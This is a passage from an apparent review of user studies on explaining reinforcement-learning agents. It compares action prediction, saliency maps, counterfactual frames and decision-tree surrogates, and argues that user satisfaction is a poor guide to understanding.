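Predicting what an agent will do seems like the most direct test of understanding it. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, participants predicted which of four objects it would attack. They then saw its choice and the explanation.

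No explanation was best overall, and people did not improve over time. When the agent made a seemingly strange choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to take everything into account. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

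Yet the people with both explanations wrote the best descriptions of the agent. Describing a policy and predicting its actions are therefore different skills, and a study that tests only one can mislead. Olson and colleagues did not use prediction in their study because agents can succeed at Atari games in ways that people find unintuitive. Prediction is also a poor test when two actions have almost the same Q-value, because even someone who understands the agent well may pick the wrong one. And if an agent usually repeats its last action, people can predict it well without understanding it.

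Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Pac-Man and judged whether three maps came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people could learn to read the maps to some extent. But matching a map to a clip doesn't require knowing why the agent moved.

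In the second task, participants predicted Pac-Man's next move, half from ordinary screenshots and half from saliency maps. The maps could change what people expected. In one case, 75% of the screenshot group thought Pac-Man would go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group thought it would continue down towards some pellets. But in their review of earlier work, Huber and colleagues (2021) report that neither this experiment nor the strategy-game study found a clear advantage for saliency maps in predicting actions. They add that maps have improved people's predictions of image classifiers, though people were still right only about 60% of the time.

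Better counterfactuals might help more. *RACCER* (2023) introduces a method that generates counterfactual states the agent can reach, and compares it with GANterfactual-RL in a user study. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals answered 70.94% of the questions about the agent's behaviour correctly, and those who saw RACCER's did better. Both groups received explanations, so the study doesn't measure how much either method helped compared with no explanation.

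### Following a tree by hand

In a 2026 user study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitated a Ms. Pac-Man agent, along with the feature values for four states. The participants had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

Following a path like the earlier one through F13, F7 and F11 only requires comparing a feature value with a threshold three times. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without having seen the game or knowing what the features represent.

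Accuracy on this task therefore shows that the tree is readable, not that people understand the agent. Qian and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches the tree's action, whether or not the agent would do the same. Someone who uses the tree to predict the agent will be right about this often:

share of correct predictions ≈ share of states where the person follows the tree correctly × action agreement

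If people follow a tree correctly 95% of the time and the tree agrees with the agent in 78% of states, as the LunarLander tree did with its DQN teacher, they will predict the agent's action correctly about 74% of the time. This estimate ignores the occasional mistake in following the tree that happens to give the agent's action. Even perfect predictions would not show that people knew the agent's reasons.

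Nobody could have answered the study's four questions by following the tree printed in the paper, although the paper says the questions are based on it. The tree starts by testing F13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The participants may have used an earlier version of the tree. The study also had no group without the tree, so it cannot show whether the tree improved anyone's understanding or trust.

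None of these experiments compares an outcome explanation with a surrogate of the same image-based agent. The good results for counterfactual frames come from different tasks than the study of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, so they don't show which kind of explanation helps people more.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

People can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including the group whose correct answers fell from 19 to 14.

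Explanations can also improve people's scores without making them more satisfied. In the 2023 Pac-Man study, the GANterfactual-RL group scored twice as many points as the group without counterfactuals but was no more satisfied, and probably less so (the one-sided test for higher satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996). People without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those who saw frames from Olson and colleagues' method. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated frames, and Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the frames also took extra effort.

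Effort may also explain the rankings in the second COViz study. The combination of COViz and reward bars produced the most correct answers, but 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and 28 ranked COViz alone first. One person called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only clips gave the highest satisfaction ratings and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the 2021 study, however, HIGHLIGHTS clips improved both satisfaction and understanding.

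In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations of an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The participants tended to prefer explanations of the agent's policy to explanations of a single action. This preference doesn't necessarily extend to surrogates, because the policy explanations were short texts about the expected outcomes of the agent's next several moves, whereas a surrogate is a readable copy of the whole policy. The study also asked which explanations people liked, not which ones helped them answer questions about the agent.
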